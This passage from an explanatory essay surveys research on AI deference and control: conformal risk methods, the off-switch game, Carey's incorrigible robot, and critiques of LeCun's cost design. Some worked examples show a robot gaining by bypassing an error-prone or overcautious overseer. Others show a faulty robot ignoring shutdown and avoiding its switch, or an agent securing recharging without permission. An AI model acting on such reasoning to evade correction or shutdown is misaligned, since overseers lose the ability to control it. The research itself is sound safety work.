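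*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) avoids this by limiting how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe. A cap of 3 lets the new policy take any action at most three times as often as the safe one. If the safe policy breaks a cup in 1% of cases, the new policy can't break one in more than 3%. Reweighting data from the safe policy usually gives a sharper estimate of the new policy's risk than this bound does. The method starts with a strict cap and loosens it only as long as the estimated risk, with a safety correction, stays within the allowed risk.

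This requires knowing how probable each action is under both the new policy and the safe policy. A planner that returns the lowest-energy plan doesn't supply these probabilities, so the designer would have to make it choose actions at random with known probabilities. The new policy also can't take any action that the safe policy never takes.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without exchangeability altogether. They give the agent a single setting λ, where a higher value means bolder decisions, and adjust it after every decision:

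new λ = λ + η(ε − loss)

Here ε is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose a broken cup counts as a loss of 1, ε is 0.05 and η is 0.1. Each safe push then raises λ by 0.005 and each broken cup lowers it by 0.095, so 19 safe pushes balance one broken cup. If cups break more often than once in 20 pushes, λ falls and the robot becomes more careful.

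The average loss after t decisions is at most

ε + [ (λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K ] / t

where λ₁ is the starting value, λ_safe is a setting cautious enough to keep the average loss within ε, and K is the number of steps that this caution may need to take effect. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one arranged by an adversary. If λ starts 1 above the safe value and K is 1, the second term is 11/t. The average loss could therefore still be 16% after 100 decisions, but at most 6.1% after 1,000. This is fine for cups but not for accidents that must never happen, because the agent becomes careful only after suffering losses.

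Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, with pedestrians from recorded video. At three of the four values of η they tried, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the lowest value, it adapted too slowly and hit someone. A planner that avoided conformal sets around the pedestrians took 25 to 27 seconds, because an error about a distant person made all the sets grow until the robot had nowhere to go. This planner also had collisions, including some where pedestrians walked into the robot while it was standing still.

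### An agent that cannot simply stop

Abstaining can be unsafe, because stopping, waiting and asking are actions with their own outcomes. The robot in the crowd abstained and still had an accident. The proof for conformal decision theory therefore assumes that a safe setting exists, and Lekeufack and colleagues say that establishing this requires knowledge of the particular domain.

Chow's rule can handle this if the penalty for abstaining, d(x), depends on the situation x, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). The system then answers only when p > 1 − d(x). Suppose a self-driving car on a motorway detects something ahead that is probably a plastic bag, and driving on has a 2% chance of causing a crash. Braking hard has a 0.1% chance of causing an equally bad crash if the road behind is empty, and a 10% chance if a lorry is close behind. The car should brake in the first case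 and drive on in the second, although its uncertainty about the object is the same in both. To tell the cases apart, the car needs a world model that predicts the consequences of braking.

Whatever makes the main prediction unreliable may also affect the prediction for the fallback. In thick fog, for example, a car can't see the lorry behind it any better than the object ahead. Engineers therefore prefer a fallback that they can test separately. Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if braking from it avoids every collision and ends in a state that stays safe. An action counts as a hazard if it leads to a state that isn't recoverable, even if the action itself causes no collision. From a recoverable state, the agent can safely refuse an action and brake, because braking keeps the state recoverable. The brake passed all 2,500 checks in the maze, where only the ball moves, but this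 doesn't show that a car can safely stop in a motorway lane, where other vehicles are moving.

When simply stopping is not enough, the fallback can be a separate policy. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that switches to a fallback controller when its world model predicts too high a chance of spilling a bottle at any point in the planned movement. Seo and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar situations is not enough, because the robot also needs a way to respond to them. They train their own fallback policy in a world model, so the quality of that model limits how well the policy works.

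A fallback also has to be available in time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If it can identify obstacles only 50 metres ahead, it will be too late to stop when it becomes unsure about one. To be able to stop, it has to keep its speed below about 24 metres per second before any uncertainty arises.

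## Deference to a human overseer

A robot clearing a table finds a chipped cup and considers throwing it away. It can predict the outcome almost perfectly, so an agent that abstains only when it doubts its forecasts would go ahead, even though the owner may want to keep the cup. Even without doubts about the outcome, the robot has a reason to leave the decision to the owner if it is unsure what the owner wants and believes that the owner knows better.

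### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation with a robot and a human. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good a particular action would be. It moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which may involve disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

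Suppose throwing the cup away is worth +1 if the owner is glad to be rid of it (probability 0.9) and −5 if it was a keepsake (probability 0.1).

value of acting = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

value of waiting for a perfect judge = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The robot gains 0.5 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is highly confident that it is good.

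The robot gains from waiting only if the human's choice carries information about whether the action is good. If the human pressed the switch with probability one half regardless of the action, waiting would be worth 0.2 and the robot would do better to act. The robot would also do better to act if only lightning could trip the switch.

Real people make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice at a rate ε, whether the action is good or bad, then

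value of waiting = 0.9(1 − ε) − 0.5ε = 0.9 − 1.4ε

This drops below 0.4 when ε exceeds about 36%, and above that the robot does better by bypassing the owner. Bypassing the owner is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

The value of waiting also depends on which kind of mistake the owner makes. If the owner blocks every bad action but also vetoes 60% of the good ones, waiting is worth only 0.36, so the robot has a reason to bypass the kind of overcautious supervisor a designer might choose. In this two-outcome example, the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its two possible values and the two error rates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also reduces the general case, with any beliefs and any pattern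 of human error, to five statistics.

Human mistakes do less damage if they happen mostly when little is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model. At one setting of their formula, the owner wrongly stops the +1 action 27% of the time but allows the −5 action only 0.7% of the time. The overall error rate is 24%, and waiting is worth 0.65. If the owner had the same 24% error rate for both actions, waiting would be worth 0.56.

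### Perfect forecasts and a fixed cost

If the robot is certain that throwing the cup away is worth +1, it gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge, because acting and waiting are both worth 1. Any drawback to waiting then makes acting the better choice. For example, waiting is worth only 0.99 if the owner errs 1% of the time, or if the question takes up owner's time worth 0.01. The uncertain robot would give up as much as 0.5 for a perfect judge's answer, or 0.5 − 1.4ε for the answer of a judge who errs with probability ε.

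A planner with a fixed cost function has this problem whether or not it uses probabilities. Computing the normalizer Z would let the planner work out expected costs, but it would still treat its cost function as correct. If its forecasts are perfect, it is in the same position as the certain robot and may not defer at all, because an owner's shout of "stop" changes neither the forecasts nor the costs.

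An agent with a fixed cost function can still have reason to listen to a human who knows a relevant fact that it doesn't. The owner may shout because the cup is full of paint that would leak through the bin. A robot whose world model links objections to such facts could treat the shout as evidence about the outcome. But this reason to defer disappears as the robot's forecasts improve, so a better world model could make the robot less deferential.

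*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems from machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. The uncertainty in the game is about the human's utilities, which the robot estimates from the preferences the human communicates, so the result is not an argument against unnormalized world models. An energy-based planner could have this kind of uncertainty, and making a planner fully probabilistic does not guarantee it.

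### Wrong beliefs and private information

The theorem about waiting assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if a programmer makes a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's reward function turns the −50 into +54.

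The faulty robot is as uncertain about the human's preferences as a working one, but the uncertainty doesn't help because the gamble looks better than the safe option either way. The robot ignores the human's advice and even an instruction to shut down, since shutting down is worth 0. In 5% of cases, the gamble is harmful and the robot is faulty, which lowers the average value by 2.5. The other cases can't offset this because no outcome is worth more than 2.

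Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown instruction solves the problem in this game. The human recommends the safe option and switches off any robot that takes the gamble, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. However, if the faulty robot can reach the same end by a route without a switch, it will.

Carey tests two patches for this. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a properly working robot shut down, so the robot achieves nothing. The second, utility indifference, gives the robot exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected if it shuts down. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as reusing the switch's hardware. Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for the case where every other safeguard has failed, so it should rely on as few things working correctly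 as possible, perhaps one small verified module, rather than on all of the robot's beliefs.

An agent with correct beliefs still may not defer to its overseer if the two know different things. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows which operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations of computer and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

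| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best strategy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the user more information makes the assistant ask less often under the best policy and raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

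In these examples, the user benefits from the assistant's independence because both have the same payoff. This is uncomfortable because an observer would see the same behavior from Carey's faulty robot, which acts without asking. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking does not itself reduce the payoff, and cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the original game's main conclusions depend on this assumption.

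An assistant can always defer to the user and still act optimally if the user knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the user everything it has observed. Either condition is hard for a JEPA to meet, because its planner may represent a plan's predicted final state as a list of 192 numbers, which a person asked to approve the plan can't interpret. A decoder could translate part of the list, but Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can lead to less deference than none.

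### Several cost functions instead of one

A designer can make an energy-based planner uncertain about its objective by giving it several weighted candidate cost functions. For example, a chipped cup might be rubbish under one function, weighted 90%, and a keepsake under another, weighted 10%. Normalizing these weights is trivial because there are only two, even if nobody can normalize the world model.

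The weights alone don't produce deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it had the average one. On average, throwing the cup away is worth 0.4, so the robot throws it away. To defer, the planner has to include asking the owner among its actions, predict how the owner would answer under each cost function, and make the rest of the plan depend on the answer. CoLaP's branching plans depend on observations of the world in a similar way.

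Suppose the owner errs 10% of the time and says no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cup is a keepsake rises from 10% to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Throwing the cup away is now worth 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the robot leaves it. A "no" stops changing the robot's decision when the error rate reaches 36%, the same threshold as before.

This approach requires the cost functions to share a scale, because doubling one doubles its influence on the average. The robot also defers less over time, since each answer reduces its uncertainty and therefore its reason to ask again. If the right cost function isn't on the list, the robot can become confident in a wrong one, as Carey objected.

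A planner can do without the weights by judging each option by its worst value across the candidate cost functions.

| Option | Cup is rubbish | Cup is a keepsake | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | +1 | −5 | −5 |
| Ask an owner who never errs | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an owner who errs 10% of the time | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This robot never throws a cup away without permission, even if the cup is very unlikely to be a keepsake. If the owner can make mistakes, the robot doesn't ask for permission either, because there is a small risk that the owner will give the wrong answer. It leaves every cup on the table instead.

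Applying the penalized worst case to cost functions instead of outcomes avoids this. If the designer discounts the keepsake function by 3 units for being implausible, throwing the cup away scores −5 + 3 = −2, asking the fallible owner scores 0.9 and leaving the cup scores 0, so the robot asks. With a discount above 5.9, it throws the cup away without asking. Whether the robot defers therefore depends on the discount the designer chooses, just as it depended on the weights.

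Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), deals with the paralysis differently. At any step it can hand control to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps a set of the world models most plausible given its data, much as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across that set.

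In a simplified example, three world models assign a push values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the agent expects the mentor to achieve 0.6. The agent's own worst case is 0.1, which is below 0.6, so it hands control to the mentor. If observations made while the mentor is in control rule out the third model, the worst case rises to 0.8 and the agent acts for itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause an event that has never happened before, even if the designer hasn't listed the events to avoid. They also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

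These theorems describe an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, and they assume that its set of possible models includes a correct one. Like the theorem behind Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, they don't cover an ensemble of energy models. The mentor also has less authority than someone with an off switch, because the mentor acts only when the agent chooses to hand over control and can't take control back if the agent stops asking for help.

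### A fixed cost for overriding people

LeCun proposes writing obedience into the agent's cost function. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own approach, which hard-wires guardrails including empathy and subservience to humans. He would also add many low-level rules, such as not running people over. In the *Dædalus* conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss AI systems that solve individual research problems better than people do, and LeCun says that "we will still be their boss" and decide what they work on.

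A penalty for overriding people can make a robot defer even when it is certain about what they want. If a robot is certain that throwing the cup away is worth 1, a penalty of 2 for acting against an objection makes it obey. This is close to the hard-coded shutdown that worked in Carey's game. But a penalty of 2 wouldn't stop Carey's faulty robot, which values its gamble at up to 54. A strict constraint would, as long as the robot recognizes every plan that violates it.

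The penalty for overriding a human gives the robot a reason to obey, but no reason to ask before it acts. If the robot throws the cup away while the owner is out of the room, it hasn't overridden anyone. The designer could also penalize acting without approval, but the robot would then ask about everything. The planner also has to compute the penalty from predicted representations, which may omit relevant details. Mootz and colleagues' world model left out a block that made some actions dangerous, and an encoder could also leave out a hand raised to stop the robot.

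Steven Byrnes makes a broader criticism in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). In his 2022 paper, LeCun calls the hard-wired part of the cost the "intrinsic cost" and suggests some things it might include. Byrnes argues that several of them work against human control. For example, a robot with a built-in cost for a low battery has a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives, and so do many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell.

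Other terms in LeCun's proposal, such as a low cost for seeing people happy, are supposed to make the agent kind. LeCun doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would rate video frames on questions like "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?", a network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designer would freeze that network inside the cost module. An agent that strapped people to beds and gave them endless heroin would then get excellent ratings.

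Byrnes identifies two places where such a design has to generalize beyond its training data. The frozen network has to rate scenes unlike those that people labelled, and the trainable critic, which estimates future costs, has to judge plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent searches for highly rated plans, so it favors any that the network or the critic wrongly rates as excellent.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that the cost module probably reads the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the problem of unfamiliar scenes but would make labelling harder, because people would have to judge representations they can't interpret. It is also unclear how a fixed cost module could keep reading representations that change as the world model learns. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the representations into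 text, and updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up. A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to the architecture to meet Byrnes's objections.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that could invent technology, and a robot that pushes cups is unlikely to scheme for access to a charger. But the argument about search also applies to present-day planners, as Tian and colleagues' experiments showed. Search would put the same pressure on a learned detector of human disapproval, which is a good reason to prefer a physical switch whose signal doesn't pass through a learned network.

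LeCun still treats such failures as engineering mistakes. In an interview with Fortune, reported in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he discussed recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Better sandboxes would help, but an agent that does exactly what it was asked, and has no doubt that this is what people want, gains nothing from having an off switch.

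### Who is more likely to be right

In many practical settings, people agree on what counts as a right answer, and the question is whether the machine or a person is more likely to find it. Research on this problem is called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system on cases that include both the right answer and a human expert's decision. The system has a classifier, which gives answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case to the expert.

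If deferring a case to the expert carries no extra penalty, the best rule is to defer when the expert is more likely than the machine to be right on that case. This can differ from Chow's rule for abstaining, which compares the machine's chance of being right with a fixed threshold.

| Machine's chance of being right | Expert's chance of being right | Chow's rule, abstaining costs 0.2 | Learning to defer |
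|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | Abstain | Answer |
| 85% | 95% | Answer | Defer |

Mozannar and Sontag's training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The loss for each case is

−ln p(right answer) − ln p(defer), where the second term counts only if the expert was right

Suppose two possible answers have an 80% and a 20% chance of being correct, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the network assigns 42% and 11% to the two answers and 47% to "defer", so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that a flexible enough network that minimizes it makes the best possible decisions about when to defer.

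An energy model could make the same choice without a normalizer by assigning an energy to "defer" and picking the option with the lowest energy. But a designer may also want to know how reliable the expert is, perhaps to judge whether a small improvement justifies taking up the expert's time. Mozannar and Sontag's method estimates the expert's chance of being right as p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of "defer". This gives the correct 90% when p is 0.474, but an impossible 150% when p is 0.6, a value that an imperfectly trained network could produce.

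*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) fixes this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option. The classifier for "defer" directly estimates the probability that the expert is right, so the estimate can't exceed 100%. Their loss function is also consistent, and in their experiments the estimates were better calibrated without reducing accuracy.

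Both guarantees assume a flexible network. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that with a restricted class of models, these losses can fail to find a division of labour that makes no mistakes, even if the class contains one. Later research, much of it cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), extends the approach to several experts, to experts who vary over time, and to adversarial attacks.

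A planner that used this rule would compare its own chance of success with a person's, and the optimizer's curse would distort the comparison. Suppose the planner gives its best plan a 95% chance of success, but the true chance is 70% and a person would succeed 85% of the time. The planner would keep a task it should hand over, because the search inflates its estimate of its own success but not its estimate of the person's. A fair comparison would measure how often the planner's chosen plans and the person succeed on the same kinds of task.
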